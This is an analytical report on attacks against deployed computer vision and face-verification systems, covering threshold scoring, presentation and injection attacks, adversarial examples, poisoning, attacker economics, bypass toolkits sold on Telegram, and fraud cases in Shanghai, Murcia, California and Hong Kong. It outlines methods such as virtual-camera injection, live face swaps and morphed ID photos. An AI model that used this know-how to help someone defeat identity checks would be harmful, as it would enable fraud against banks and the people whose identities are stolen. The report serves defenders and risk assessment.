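# Attacks on deployed computer vision systems: incentives, documented cases and how organisations respond

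## How a vision system reaches a decision and where it can be deceived

Computer vision systems draw conclusions from images and video. Companies and public bodies use them to verify bank customers' identities, block harmful pictures, read number plates and steer vehicles. An attack is a deliberate attempt to make such a system give a wrong answer, usually because somebody gains from the error.

Researchers have known since 2013 that small changes to an image can greatly change a neural network's output, and most work since then has examined single models in the laboratory. A deployed system, meaning one in real use by an organisation or its customers, contains much more than a model. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020) describes the weaknesses that a team from Microsoft and the University of Washington found when it had full access to deployed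 systems with millions of users. The weaknesses were often in the ordinary program code that combined the outputs of several models, and making each model more accurate did not remove them. Finding where a deception can enter therefore requires following an image through the whole system.

### From scene to action

A bank that opens accounts by phone may ask the applicant to photograph a driving licence and then hold the phone up to their face. The camera captures the face, the light on it, and anything else the applicant chooses to hold in front of the lens, and turns the scene into pixels. The bank's app and the phone's operating system collect the frames and send them to a server, where a program finds the face and crops away the background. The model then turns the cropped picture into numbers. It is a neural network, a large mathematical function whose settings come from training on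 labelled examples. A simple rule compares a score computed from those numbers with a threshold, the score at which the system declares a match. Depending on the result, the account opens or the app turns the applicant away.

A social network's image filter involves fewer steps than a car's vision system. The network has no camera of its own, so it starts with a file the user uploads. A model estimates how likely the picture is to show, say, nudity, and the software blocks the post if the estimate exceeds a set threshold. In a car, cameras deliver a continuous stream of frames, a model marks pedestrians and signs in each one, and other software decides whether to brake.

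These differences determine which part of the path an attacker can alter. Someone who uploads a picture controls every pixel and can simply swap the picture for another. Someone who wants to fool a passing car has no access to the pixels and must change the street, by projecting a false object onto the road or making a physical one. Evtimov and colleagues point out that this is much harder, because projections need special equipment or a particular set-up, and physical objects designed to mislead a model require expert knowledge of that model.

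### How a face becomes a score

Face verification compares a face with one claimed identity, as when a phone unlocks for its owner. Face identification searches for a face among many enrolled people, as when police run a picture from a street camera against a database. The computation is much the same for both, and *SoK* (Wenger, Shan and colleagues, 2021), a survey of tools for avoiding face recognition, treats verification as identification against a database of one person.

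The model converts each cropped face into a feature vector, or embedding, which is a fixed-length list of numbers, often several hundred. No single number stands for nose length or eye colour. Training on millions of labelled photographs pushes the vectors of one person's pictures close together and those of different people apart. Training takes so much data and computing that many companies and government agencies buy or license a finished model, as Wenger and colleagues note.

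Call the vector of the licence photograph u and the vector of the selfie v. A common measure of their closeness is the cosine of the angle between them, and the system accepts the applicant if

u·v / (|u||v|) ≥ t

where t is the threshold. The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products. The bottom multiplies the lengths of the two vectors, so that only their directions count. With vectors of two numbers one can do the sum by hand: for u = (3, 4) and v = (4, 3) the top is 12 + 12 = 24, each vector has length 5, and the score is 24/25 = 0.96. Vectors that point the same way score 1, and vectors at right angles score 0.

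Suppose, with invented numbers, that the bank sets its threshold at 0.50, which corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees. The true owner of a licence takes a selfie and scores 0.78 against her own photograph. Her score is below 1 because the light differs and she is six years older. A stranger who picks up her phone scores 0.21, and the app refuses him. An attacker who has studied the owner's pictures and used makeup to look like her scores 0.55, which is above the threshold, so the app accepts her.

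The bank could keep this attacker out by raising the threshold to 0.60, but it would then lock out the account's owner if they scored only 0.58 in a dim room. Raising the threshold lowers the false match rate, which is the share of comparisons between different people that wrongly pass, but increases the false non-match rate, which is the share of comparisons of a person with themselves that wrongly fail. Operators usually choose a threshold that keeps the false match rate low, since a genuine customer can take another picture or log in some other way.

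### What the false match rate leaves out

*Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sets requirements for proving one's identity online. Biometric checks, which recognise people by bodily or behavioural traits, must have a false match rate of one in 10,000 or better. Testers measure that rate with zero-effort impostors, people who present their own faces without trying to look like anyone else. In the invented example, these are the people who score around 0.21. A test could compare a million such pairs and measure the rate very precisely, but the result would not reflect the attacker who scored 0.55. NIST allows biometrics only a limited role partly because the rate "does not account for active impersonation attacks".

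Besides make-up, people who try to be matched have other advantages over random strangers. They can get hold of the victim's face, because anybody can photograph it. They can also choose the victim. If a system performs exactly at NIST's limit, a thief with 10,000 stolen identity documents would match one of them, on average, without a disguise. Attackers can also try again. Evtimov and colleagues observed that attackers seldom succeeded at the first attempt, even when they knew every component of the system, and therefore recommend that a system stop responding after several wrong inputs.

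The guidelines set a separate limit for deliberate attacks. Tests before deployment should show that a system accepts fewer than 7% of attempts in which an impostor shows the camera something false. That is 700 times the limit for random strangers, which is one in 10,000. The ratio does not measure real risk, because the limits apply to different groups of people and the higher one is a recommendation while the lower one is a requirement. It does show that a rate of one in 10,000 for strangers is little assurance against an attacker. If a system checks for false presentations, the guidelines also allow ten failures in a row before requiring a delay. At a rate of exactly 7%, and assuming for simplicity that attempts are independent, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about half the time.

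### Where manipulation enters the path

In a presentation attack, the attacker shows a real camera something false, such as a photograph, a screen or a mask. The camera and the software that processes its images work as intended.

In an injection attack, the attacker bypasses the camera's lens and feeds the software forged images or video in place of live footage from the camera. NIST's *Threats and Security Considerations* gives the example of a deepfake, a synthetic video of a real person, used to impersonate the holder of a stolen driving licence. Biometric Update's *FIDO testing experts address deepfake threat and biometrics certification changes* (2026) reports a talk by Chris Allgrove of the testing firm Ingenium Biometrics Laboratory. He said false images can enter through the camera feed, the app or device itself, or the connection between the app and the remote server that makes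 the decision. He also said that vendors disagree about how much of this route they are responsible for protecting.

Liveness detection checks that a live person is present at the moment of capture. One method, which Stephanie Schuckers of the University of North Carolina at Charlotte presented in the same talk, displays random shapes on the user's screen and looks for their reflections, in the right order, in the user's eyes. NIST treats liveness detection as one part of detecting presentation attacks, while Schuckers uses "liveness" for defences against both presentation and injection attacks, so a buyer should ask which attacks a product's "liveness detection" covers. A check that looks for the edge of a sheet of paper or the glare of a screen will find neither in an injected video. Injection has a separate specification, iTeh Standards' *Biometric data injection attack detection*.

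An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered by calculation against a model so that the model misreads it. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Vulnerabilities*, write it as

x_adv = x + δ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where x is the original image, δ the alteration and ε a limit on its size. Within that limit the attacker looks for the δ that moves the model's output furthest from what it was. A gradient-based attack finds it by computing how each pixel change moves the output and then shifting the pixels in the direction that does the most damage. In the illustration that Guo and colleagues give, a model labels a photograph as a robin with 98.23% confidence. After a change of at most 4 steps on the 255-step brightness scale in any pixel, which a person cannot see, the model assigns a wrong label.

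Computing those changes directly requires the model's internal settings. In its classification of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025) calls an attacker with full knowledge of the system "white-box" and one with little or none "black-box". A black-box attacker can submit images and study the system's answers, or can compute an adversarial example on a substitute model that may also work on the real one.

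"Adversarial example" describes how someone made an image, while "presentation" and "injection" describe how it entered the system, so the categories overlap. A calculated pattern hidden in an uploaded file is only an adversarial example, but the same kind of pattern on spectacle frames worn in front of a camera is also a presentation attack. The physical version has to survive changes in light, angle and printing, and it tends to be unstable on video. Evtimov and colleagues found that the model's output was close to what the attacker wanted in some frames and far from it in others.

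Evasion is the broader term for using any means to change what a trained system sees so that it gives a wrong answer. Putting a strip of tape over a number plate is evasion and requires no mathematics. Evtimov and colleagues judged such unsophisticated attacks to be more probable than adversarial examples and just as hard to defend against. They based this judgement on experience at one company, though gradient-based attacks seem to be rare in practice.

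Poisoning happens before all of these, during training. The attacker adds or changes training examples so that the finished model has a fault. In one variant, called a backdoor, the fault has no effect until the attacker shows the model a particular pattern.

A face system can also be deceived through its reference records, the stored faces it compares new ones against. For example, a fraudster might apply for an account with a forged licence that bears a victim's name and the fraudster's own photograph. The selfie matches the licence because both show the fraudster. The face comparison works correctly, but the document check fails to detect the forgery. Many frauds described as attacks on face recognition could be of this kind, and a record that mentions only a passed face check is not enough to tell.

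### Intent, error and proof

An attacker may want the system to mistake them for a particular person, or only to fail to recognise them. In the invented example, the impersonator has to raise her score against one chosen face to 0.50, while a person avoiding recognition can make any change that pushes the score against their own face below 0.50. A standards text on nlfnorm.cz makes the same distinction for testers: an impostor typically has to get past the detection of false presentations, pass the quality checks and also match, whereas a concealer does not need to match anyone. A success rate for one aim is therefore a poor guide to the other. The terminology can also mislead, since NIST, in its tests of face analysis software, uses "evasion" only for trying not to look like oneself.

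Systems also fail when nobody is attacking them. At a false match rate of one in 10,000, a search among 100,000 enrolled people would return about ten wrong matches. Mud on a number plate may come from a wet road or from the driver's hand, and the camera records the same picture. Engineers call protection against innocent failure safety and protection against attackers security. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, surveyed 139 people who work with machine learning and found that they conflated the two. A system's operators often cannot tell whether an unusual input is an attack or merely something the training data lacked. Evidence of intent usually has to come from outside the image, for example from a confession, a purchase of equipment or a pattern of repeated attempts.

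A deliberate and successful attack can be either an incident or an exercise. An incident is an attack carried out without permission against a system in use, while an exercise is an attack by researchers or an authorised team to test a system. Collections of cases often include both. *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (2024), from the US non-profit research organisation MITRE, announces new case studies "based on real-world attacks or realistic red teaming exercises" (a red team is a group that plays the attacker). An exercise can prove that an attack is possible, but not that any criminal has tried it.

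Evidence about attacks on deployed systems comes from police and court records, measurements of altered images on the internet, reports of evasion on the road and in war, tests of products on sale, incident databases, vendors' statistics and surveys of practitioners. For each case, it matters whether the system was in use, whether the act was deliberate and whether it worked. A fraud conviction can establish the first two without showing whether the face check failed or the fraudster used a stolen password. In a closed-track test, testers may deliberately and successfully deceive a car model that thousands of people drive, but no one is harmed. A vendor's count of the attacks its software blocked covers failed attempts and omits successful ones that nobody noticed.

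## What attackers gain from deceiving these systems

Organisations save staff and time by using computer vision to make decisions, but this also gives outsiders a reason to interfere with what the camera captures. An impostor who passes a bank's face check can open an account and use it to take out a loan or receive stolen money. An impostor who handed a bank clerk a false passport risked arrest on the spot, whereas one who fails an online check loses a few minutes and perhaps the price of a forged document, and can try again.

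Anyone can also supply the input to these systems. A bank has to accept selfies from new customers it doesn't know, and often nobody looks at the pictures before the software acts on them. The World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026) studies fraud against know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which banks use to verify new customers' identities. It describes a particular danger where a bank relies on automated or unsupervised checks alone.

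A method that works against one organisation may work against others, because many of them buy the same software. L33tz, in *Hackers Expose Age-Verification Software Powering Surveillance Web*, lists OpenAI, the game platform Roblox, Heritage Bank and the ride-sharing service Lime as users of one identity-checking company, Persona. Biometric Update's *New deepfake tool shows why face alone is no longer proof* argues that attackers can often adapt a method to other platforms with similar suppliers, prompts and thresholds. A project described in Laskov's *Biometric authentication and how to bypass it* (2026) provides some support for this. The security researchers Dan Borgogno and Javier Bernardo spent eight months testing five face-check kits, ready-made components that developers build into their apps, and eight Android banking and finance apps. At least one bypass worked on each kit and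 each app. This suggests that the weaknesses are common, although it does not show that any single bypass worked on all thirteen.

### The expected gain from one attempt

Whether an attack is worth trying depends on more than its chance of success. A simple model of the average gain per attempt is

expected gain = pV − c − qL

where p is the chance of passing the check, V the value of passing, c the cost of the attempt, q the chance that somebody catches the attacker, and L what the attacker then loses.

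In a hypothetical case, a fraudster tries to open bank accounts in other people's names. One attempt in fifty passes (p = 0.02), and each account yields $5,000 in credit. An attempt costs $10. One attempt in a thousand leads to an arrest (q = 0.001), which costs the fraudster $20,000. The expected gain per attempt is 0.02 × 5,000 − 10 − 0.001 × 20,000 = 100 − 10 − 20 = $70, so the fraud is profitable even though 49 of every 50 attempts fail.

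If the bank lets a new account move no more than $500, the first term falls from $100 to $10 and the fraudster loses an average of $20 per attempt, even though the model still wrongly passes one fake in fifty. To make the fraud unprofitable by improving the model alone, the bank would have to bring p below 0.6%, because the attacker's $30 of costs is 0.6% of $5,000. However, the cap also stops honest new customers from moving more than $500, and if it expires after a month, a patient fraudster can wait until then.

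The answer depends on the attacker's circumstances. Biometric Update's *KYC bypass tools sold on Telegram to defeat biometric checks* reports that many of the syndicates that buy tools for beating face checks operate from Cambodia and Myanmar, where government oversight is limited. For a group that doesn't fear the police, qL is close to zero. The capped account in the example then breaks even instead of losing $20, so the bank would need a lower cap.

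An average p of 2% can also mean either that every attempt has a 2% chance of success or that a method always works against one bank in fifty and never against the rest. In the second case, an attacker can try all fifty banks once, at a total cost of $1,500 including the risk of arrest, and then return to the one that let him in. Each further account there brings in $4,970 until the bank notices. A supplier's weakness therefore matters more than its average error rate suggests, and it matters how quickly an organisation spots a run of similar successes.

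### How two papers weigh cost and impact

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder used the term "work factor" in 1975 for the effort needed to break a system. Evtimov and colleagues apply the idea to machine learning. They argue that because perfect security is usually impossible, designers should look for defences that require few resources from the organisation but many from an attacker. They recommend comparing what an attacker stands to gain with the resources the attack requires.

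Many attacks in the research literature seem to gain the attacker too little for the effort involved. Objects that mislead depth-sensing systems are conspicuous and hard to make, and Evtimov and colleagues suspect that an attacker may not find them worth the effort. They conclude that the adversarial examples researchers study most, with tiny changes to individual pixels, are not a significant concern for deployed systems. They give no prices or success rates, so this is an informed judgement.

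Bitton, Maman and colleagues (2021) tried to quantify such judgements in *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems*. They asked eight experts to compare features of attacks in pairs, such as which of two kinds of access is harder to obtain, and turned the answers into weights. The experts agreed fairly well (0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1). They gave the most weight to what an attacker must already have or know, and less to the damage done or the success rate. They considered a copy of the model file the hardest thing to get, and thought it easy to influence what a sensor records, for example by changing an object in front of a camera.

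Attacks that need only the system's outputs ranked among the most severe. Poisoning scored low despite its impact because the attacker must be able to write to the training data.

Bitton and colleagues then calculate risk as impact multiplied by likelihood, and work through two attacks on an imaginary company. In the first, the attacker sends inputs to the company's public prediction service until one is misread. The impact is 0.33 and the likelihood about 0.6, so the risk is 0.2. The second attack poisons the training data, which has twice the impact, at 0.66. But the attacker must break into a web server (likelihood 0.71) and then a database (0.61) before the poisoning can work (0.35). Multiplying the impact by these three likelihoods gives a risk of 0.1. They advise the company to deal with the first attack before the second.

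That ranking is fragile. The likelihoods come from a general scale for software flaws rather than counts of real attacks. The paper also applies the scale inconsistently. Its formula gives 0.35 to high-performing attacks and 0.71 to low-performing ones, but its worked example gives 0.35 to a low-performing attack. The example's order makes more sense, so the formula probably contains an error. If the formula is used as written, the second attack scores 0.2, the same as the first.

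More importantly for an organisation deciding what to protect, "impact" here means the kind of harm, such as tampering or denial of service, regardless of how much money is at stake. In the invented case, a $500 cap on new accounts removes the fraudster's profit but would leave the score unchanged.

### Who attacks, and for what

Fraudsters attack these systems for money, as police and court records from Shanghai and Spain illustrate. The World Economic Forum lists their aims as loan fraud, money laundering and collecting payouts through accounts that the named holder does not control. A launderer values an account for how much money can pass through it before the bank closes it. According to Biometric Update, fraudsters win a victim's trust and persuade them to make a false investment, and launderers move the money into a cryptocurrency, usually Tether, through bank accounts they obtained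 by getting past identity checks. The blockchain analysis firm Chainalysis estimates that crypto scams and fraud took in around $17 billion in 2025. Only some of that money will have passed through accounts opened with a false face, but the total helps to explain why launderers would pay for access.

Other attackers' gains are harder to value in money. Someone selling banned goods may get orders from an advertisement whose picture gets past a filter for even a few hours. The usual penalty is a deleted account, so L is small. A driver who tapes over a number plate saves only one toll or fine each time, but a commuter can do this twice a day with the same tape.

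Minors want access to services that estimate age from a selfie, and adults may want to avoid the same check for other reasons. L33tz reports that three activists looking for a way around the chat app Discord's planned face scan instead found the supplier's program files publicly accessible.

A protester may deceive a camera purely for publicity, which would ruin a fraud. Armed forces deceive these systems to survive. A crew hiding its vehicle from an enemy drone will accept an expensive and unreliable method, because even a small reduction in the chance of being hit may be worth more to them than any equipment.

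Researchers attack systems to publish, and one success may be enough for a paper or a conference talk. They can spend eight months on the work, as Borgogno and Bernardo did, without having to recover the cost from the apps they defeat. If they have permission, they also have little to fear from the police. A criminal can therefore expect to lose from some published attacks and to gain from some methods that are too dull to publish.

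### The trade in tools

Few fraudsters need to develop their own method. *Researchers uncover Android toolkit built to fool live identity checks* (Okunytė, 2026), published by the news site Cybernews in August 2026, describes a toolkit that makes saved photographs, recorded video or a remotely controlled stream look like live pictures from the phone's camera. This injection attack tool works on the phone itself rather than inside one bank's app, so somebody who has prepared a phone can use it against several identity-checking services (*Researchers Detail an Android Toolkit That Feeds Fake Video*, ID Tech, 2026). In the model, the preparation is a fixed cost, and each further target lowers the average cost of an attempt.

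Cybernews did not show that the toolkit earns anyone money. It found no evidence that an identity-checking company had accepted a false identity through it, and said that few people may have downloaded it. The toolkit requires extensive changes to the phone that an ordinary user could not make. Those changes weaken the phone's protection, so the operator probably needs a separate handset. According to ID Tech, companies' checks differ, and many combine the camera's pictures with tests of the document, the device and the applicant's history, so a tool that can be used against many services will not necessarily pass the checks at all of them.

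Other tools and materials are openly for sale, and the materials are cheap. *The Living Dead* (Wang, Luo and Lau, 2023), a conference talk on 18 face-check kits, gave black-market prices of $5 for a person's identity document with good portraits and $300 for software with video lessons. American Banker's *$300 AI tool kits let criminals bypass bank security* (2026) reported a talk by Eric Huber of TD Bank, who said that criminals can buy everything they need for less than $300. A US Social Security number costs as little as $20 and a full background report costs $100. Biometric Update's *Deepfake-as-a-Service revolutionizing biometrics spoofing and identity fraud* reported that the security company Group-IB found fake-image services for $10 to $50 and complete invented identities for up to $15.

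Software that changes a face during a live video call costs more. Group-IB reported rents of $1,000 to $10,000. Positive Technologies' *Sale of a Tool for Bypassing KYC Authentication* (2026) records an April 2026 listing at $500 a month, or $5,000 for the source code. At the invented gain of $70 per attempt, an attacker would recover the $500 after eight attempts and the $5,000 after 72. If accounts are capped at $500, the attacker would never recover either amount.

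Buyers can find the parts they need in one marketplace. RUSI, a British defence and security research institute, describes Chinese-language marketplaces on the messaging app Telegram where thousands of merchants sell stolen data, technology and money laundering services. MIT Technology Review examined 22 public Telegram channels and groups in Chinese, Vietnamese and English that offered ways around face checks. Biometric Update reports that the sellers named well-known banks and a crypto exchange as targets. Telegram said it had removed the channels.

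An asking price is weak evidence of whether a tool works. If a tool reliably passed bank checks, its developer could earn more by using it than by renting it out for $500, although renting leaves most of the legal risk with the customers. The World Economic Forum reviewed 17 face-swapping tools discussed or advertised between July 2024 and April 2025. Only five could swap faces in real time, and only three of those could feed the result into a live check. These findings relied on the makers' claims, so the tools' real performance could be worse. The Forum also reviewed eight tools for replacing a camera's feed, of which three were free and the rest cost about $10 to $3,000. It judged that most would struggle against modern checks with changing prompts.

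Huber was more worried. He showed a video of one program getting past a crypto exchange's liveness detection in five minutes, and said that criminals were already succeeding with older technology. Group-IB counted 8,065 injection attempts against one financial institution's loan applications between January and August 2025, about a thousand a month. That volume suggests attackers thought the attempts worthwhile, but neither the count nor the video shows how often such attacks succeed.

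Automation could make attacks profitable even if few succeed. Bulatov, the chief technology officer of a company that sells document-checking software, says in *The AI fraud scheme scammers use to bypass verification systems* that fraudsters now submit so many fakes that a small rate of false acceptance is enough. But volume alone would lose money if a fake passed only as often as NIST's limit allows for a random stranger, one time in 10,000. An account worth $5,000 would then bring in an average of 50 cents per attempt, while the stolen document alone costs about $5. Fakes would have to pass at least ten times as often to cover that cost, which may not be hard for somebody who chooses the faces with care.

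### When a stolen password is cheaper

Some practitioners doubt that anyone would bother to attack their models. Their doubt is reasonable, because an attacker may find it easier to buy a password or mislead an employee than to fool a camera. Yuan, Apruzzese and Conti make a similar argument in *Multi-SpacePhish* about phishing, the use of fake websites to collect passwords. Phishing is cheap and most attempts fail, so a phisher is unlikely to spend much on defeating the software that detects such sites. When they tried easy, realistic changes on a range of detectors, performance fell by 3% to 10%, and some detectors were unaffected. The detectors mostly examined web addresses and page code instead of images, so the percentages do not carry over to vision systems, though the reasoning about effort and expense does.

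Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a stolen password costs $15 and one time in ten opens an existing account worth $5,000. With the same risk of arrest as before, the model gives an expected gain of 500 − 15 − 20 = $465. The face attack's expected gain was $70, so an attacker with both options would choose the password.

The comparison changes when the bank requires a face check as well as a password. Since 2024, Vietnamese banks have had to verify customers biometrically for transfers above 10 million dong (about $380). If each attempt to pass the face check costs $10 and one in fifty succeeds, the thief's $465 gain becomes a $26 loss, so even a mediocre check protects the account. A tool that raised the success rate above about 7% would make the theft profitable again, which gives thieves who already have passwords a reason to buy one. Cheap stolen passwords can therefore increase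 demand for ways to deceive cameras.

Opening a new account in somebody else's name is different, because there is no password to steal yet. An attacker could still mislead a bank employee, but a fully automated application may not involve one. The practitioners' argument is therefore weakest for remote account opening. It is stronger for a company whose camera protects little of value, or whose customer service desk will reset an account after a persuasive phone call. Actual prices for the alternatives would settle many of the cases in between, but few comparisons have been published.

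Paying a real person may be the cheapest alternative to faking a face. Money launderers rent bank accounts as well as opening them with stolen identities, according to Index.vn's *Biometric authentication no longer secure as cybercriminals can bypass bank security systems*. Antipov (2026), in *Паспортный контроль Claude породил странный бизнес*, reports a similar trade around Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant. To get past its identity checks, Chinese sellers turned to synthetic documents and to real people who would pose as the account's owner. A better face model would not stop a paid stand-in, who has a real face and can follow every prompt.

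## Police and court records of fraud against face checks

The best-known criminal case of fraud against a face check came from an inquiry into false invoices. China's State Taxation Administration issues the official invoices that businesses give their customers, which it uses to track payments and catch tax evasion. The South China Morning Post's *Chinese government-run facial recognition system hacked by tax fraudsters* describes how a group got past the face check on a government platform so that its shell company could issue false invoices to clients. Prosecutors in Shanghai's Hongkou District charged two people, surnamed Wu and Zhou, who had been operating since 2018.

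The group bought identity details and high-definition photographs on an online black market. An app turned each photograph into a video in which the face nodded, shook its head, blinked and opened its mouth, presumably because the platform's liveness detection required those movements. One suspect described an injection attack, in which the group used a special phone whose camera didn't start during the check, and the platform received the finished video instead. PromptRiskDB, a website that reproduces MITRE's entry on the case, lists the equipment as cheap customised phones, modified versions of the Android operating system and a virtual camera, which is a program that other apps treat as the phone's own camera.

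The false invoices led investigators to the face check, according to Yuan (2021), in *虹口检察院通报侵犯公民个人信息犯罪新类型案件*, a Shanghai newspaper's report on a press conference by the Hongkou prosecutors. In Yuan's account, the culprits sold a way around face checks and the invoice fraudsters were among their customers, whereas the South China Morning Post describes a single group doing both. The culprits made the videos that enabled these customers to issue false invoices, and used the same method to help others get into apps for government services, security, payments and shopping. The court convicted them of infringing citizens' personal information, which is a separate offence from issuing false invoices.

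Zhu's *Fraudulent use of people's personal identification in Hongkou* reports that two people were jailed and fined up to 70,000 yuan ($10,836).

### What the $77 million was

That fine is small compared with the sum usually cited for the case. In a fact sheet about ATLAS, its public collection of attacks on AI systems, MITRE (2023) reports "losses of over $77 million" from an attack on a foreign tax authority's face recognition. ATLAS includes cases submitted by outsiders, and this was one of them. AVID, another public database, goes further in *Camera Hijack Attack on Facial Recognition System* (2023), which credits a security team at the Chinese payments company Ant Group and says the two culprits managed to "fraudulently collect $77 million".

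According to the South China Morning Post, prosecutors valued the false invoices at 500 million yuan ($76.2 million). Zhu, also citing the prosecutors, reports false invoices "totaling more than 500 million yuan". *Hitting back at hack attacks* (2023), from the Chinese University of Hong Kong, whose engineers have studied the kind of software involved, also gives $76.2 million as the invoices' value.

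Zhu's conversion of the fine implies a rate of 6.46 yuan to the dollar, at which 500 million yuan comes to $77.4 million. MITRE's figure is therefore almost certainly the face value of the invoices, converted at a slightly different rate.

An invoice's face value is what the customer supposedly paid for goods or services. If nothing was sold, that money may never have changed hands. The seller of a false invoice earns a fee, and the buyer pays less tax by claiming a cost it never had. If sellers charged 2% of the face value and buyers saved tax at 25% (both rates are invented), invoices for 500 million yuan would earn the sellers 10 million yuan (about $1.5 million) and cost the treasury up to 125 million (about $19 million). The South China Morning Post reported that the scammers made "millions of yuan", which would fit a fee of roughly that size. If Yuan is right that the convicted pair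 only supplied the videos, their own share was probably smaller.

The databases' labels are misleading too. MITRE calls the case an adversarial attack and AVID files it under "Adversarial Example", but the published accounts describe a group giving the platform a moving picture of the face it was meant to match. The Shanghai case probably doesn't show that criminals use adversarial examples, or that one such attack cost a government $77 million.

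### The Murcia arrest

In August 2026 Spain's National Police announced the arrest of a man in Murcia who allegedly swapped his face during live video calls to deceive a company that issues digital certificates. People in Spain and other EU countries use these certificates to prove who they are online and to sign documents with legal effect, according to SC Media's *Cybercriminal caught after face-changing software glitch exposes identity* (2026). A certificate in somebody else's name could let a fraudster sign as that person repeatedly. Police believe the man wanted the certificates for later frauds.

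Europa Press' *Detenido al fallar la máscara facial de IA* describes the method most fully. The suspect appeared on the company's verification calls holding a forged national identity card with a digitally altered photograph, while software changed his face in real time to match the photograph. He is also said to have set up household lamps with coloured bulbs and tilted the card in front of the webcam so that it shone like a genuine hologram.

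The set-up used a forged card for a presentation attack and a false face for an injection attack, which Biometric Update's *AI fraud pushes identity defenses toward IAD and continuous verification* calls camera injection.

The investigation began when the company reported a series of suspicious requests. During one call the face-changing program lagged, and staff saw the man's own face for barely a second. Police then traced his email accounts and payments to more than 320 phone lines on 24 devices. He had taken out most of the lines under stolen identities, at shops that police located in Murcia. Police arrested him and seized an encrypted laptop, phones and storage devices.

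Police count 38 attempts by one man using the identities of more than 30 people. Help Net Security's *Split-second deepfake glitch blows digital certificate fraudster’s cover* (2026) notes that police have not said how many worked. The man seldom used the same name twice, which could mean that most attempts succeeded or that he dropped each name after a failure.

It's also unclear whether he deceived a computer vision system. Europa Press mentions staff who watched the calls but no automatic comparison of faces, so a person may have made the decision. Biometric Update argues that software for detecting injected video could have prevented the fraud, and that organisations without it have to hope for a slip like this one. That is plausible, but the article relies on the marketing chief of an identity company and cites no test of such software against the suspect's equipment. The targeted company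 had in any case noticed the run of requests.

### A real face on a forged card

A fraudster in California relied on showing their own face, altered only by a wig, which neither the Shanghai group nor the Murcia suspect could do. The state pays unemployment benefit through its Employment Development Department, which has used the private company ID.me to verify claimants since at least October 2020. Applicants enter personal details, upload a driving licence and take a selfie.

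Eric Jaklitsch of New Jersey collected names, birth dates and Social Security numbers from the dark web and used them to file at least 180 false claims between October 2020 and December 2021, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *New Jersey Man Sentenced to 6.75 Years in Prison*. To pass the face check, he obtained fake licences that combined the victims' details with photographs of himself in wigs. The Daily Beast's *Wig-Wearing Jersey Guy Scammed Facial-Recognition Company Used by Feds Out of $900K* describes one wig as large, curly and orange. The state approved dozens of the claims and had a bank post debit cards to addresses he controlled, and he withdrew the money at cash machines.

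According to PromptRiskDB, which again follows MITRE's entry, the system matched the selfie to the photograph on the licence, and both showed the same man. The face comparison was therefore correct, and the error was in accepting the licence. A more accurate face model would also have passed him. The press nevertheless treated the case as a failure of face recognition; FindBiometrics' *California Identity System Failed to Recognize Fraudster in a Wig* is typical.

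Face identification might have caught him, because comparing each new selfie with those of earlier applicants could reveal that the same man was applying repeatedly. A wig might have made him slightly harder to match by hiding his hair and part of his forehead. It might also have kept a human reviewer who saw two of his applications in one week from recognising him. This may be why he wore wigs, though he may simply have wanted to resemble his victims.

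Techdirt's *ID.me Doesn't Have Enough Humans To Backstop Its AI* quotes the Washington Post, which read the criminal complaint as saying that ID.me's systems had failed to detect bogus accounts created around the same day. ID.me presented the case as a success because it had identified the defendant through an internal investigation and referred him to federal law enforcement. Both claims can be true if the checks let him through and someone at the company later noticed the pattern.

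The known size of the fraud grew as investigators worked. Early in 2022, FindBiometrics reported that the scheme had involved at least 78 false claims, about 68 of which the state had granted, and had brought in roughly $900,000. By the sentencing in May 2023, the Justice Department put the figures at 180 claims, more than $7.5 million sought and at least $3.4 million lost.

The sentence of six years and nine months covers both the fraud that got past ID.me and a second fraud, against a loan scheme for small businesses hit by the pandemic. That scheme asked applicants for very little documentation, and the department mentions no face check in that fraud.

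### Hong Kong's altered identity cards

Hong Kong police have described three groups that used lost or stolen identity cards, and their methods varied. In August 2023 police announced the arrest of six people in one of the groups. RTHK (2023), the city's public broadcaster, reported that this was the first time police had caught fraudsters using face-swapping to take out loans in other people's names. The Standard's *Six arrested for defrauding HK200000 using deepfake face swap program* reports that between September 2022 and July 2023 the group used the cards of at least eight people to open 54 bank accounts and make up to 90 loan applications to 20 lenders. The lenders approved four of the applications, for a total of HK$200,000 (about $26,000).

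By those numbers, about 4% of the loan applications succeeded, but that isn't the success rate of the face swap. The group used face swaps in at least 20 applications, according to the South China Morning Post, and anywhere from none to all four of the loans may have come from those 20. The group also sent false proof of address and income, and a lender may turn down an applicant who passed the face check if the payslip looks wrong.

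In April 2025 police arrested eight people over a method closer to Jaklitsch's. The South China Morning Post's *8 arrested over running Hong Kong scam ring* says that the group put altered photographs on lost identity cards and used them to get past banks' checks. According to Chief Inspector Sun Yi-ki, quoted in a news report collected by the AI Incident Database, the group used at least 21 cards to make 44 applications for bank accounts, and 30 succeeded. He said that in half of the successful applications, AI software had merged a fraudster's features with the cardholder's. In the other half, the group had replaced the cardholder's photograph with the fraudster's.

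A merged face works because a face model can match it to either person. Suppose that two strangers' feature vectors score 0.21 against each other, like the strangers in the earlier example, and that merging their pictures produces a vector exactly halfway between the two. It would then score

√((1 + 0.21)/2) ≈ 0.78

against each of them, well above the invented bank's threshold of 0.50. Real merged pictures don't land exactly in the middle, and a selfie taken in different light would score lower. But there is plenty of room above the threshold. The fraudster's own selfie passes, and to a clerk who has seen the cardholder before, the card still looks roughly right.

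The merging may not have mattered much against the banks in this case. Plain replacement produced as many successes, although nobody can say which method had the higher success rate without knowing the number of attempts of each kind. Francis Fong Po-kiu, honorary president of the Hong Kong Information Technology Federation, told the South China Morning Post that banks were exposed because they hold no identity data for the whole population and so have no independent picture to compare with. If the forged card and the selfie match, the application can pass. With access to the government's own photograph, the bank could compare the selfie with a picture that the fraudster had no chance to alter. Either version of the card would then be useless unless the fraudster also disguised the selfie.

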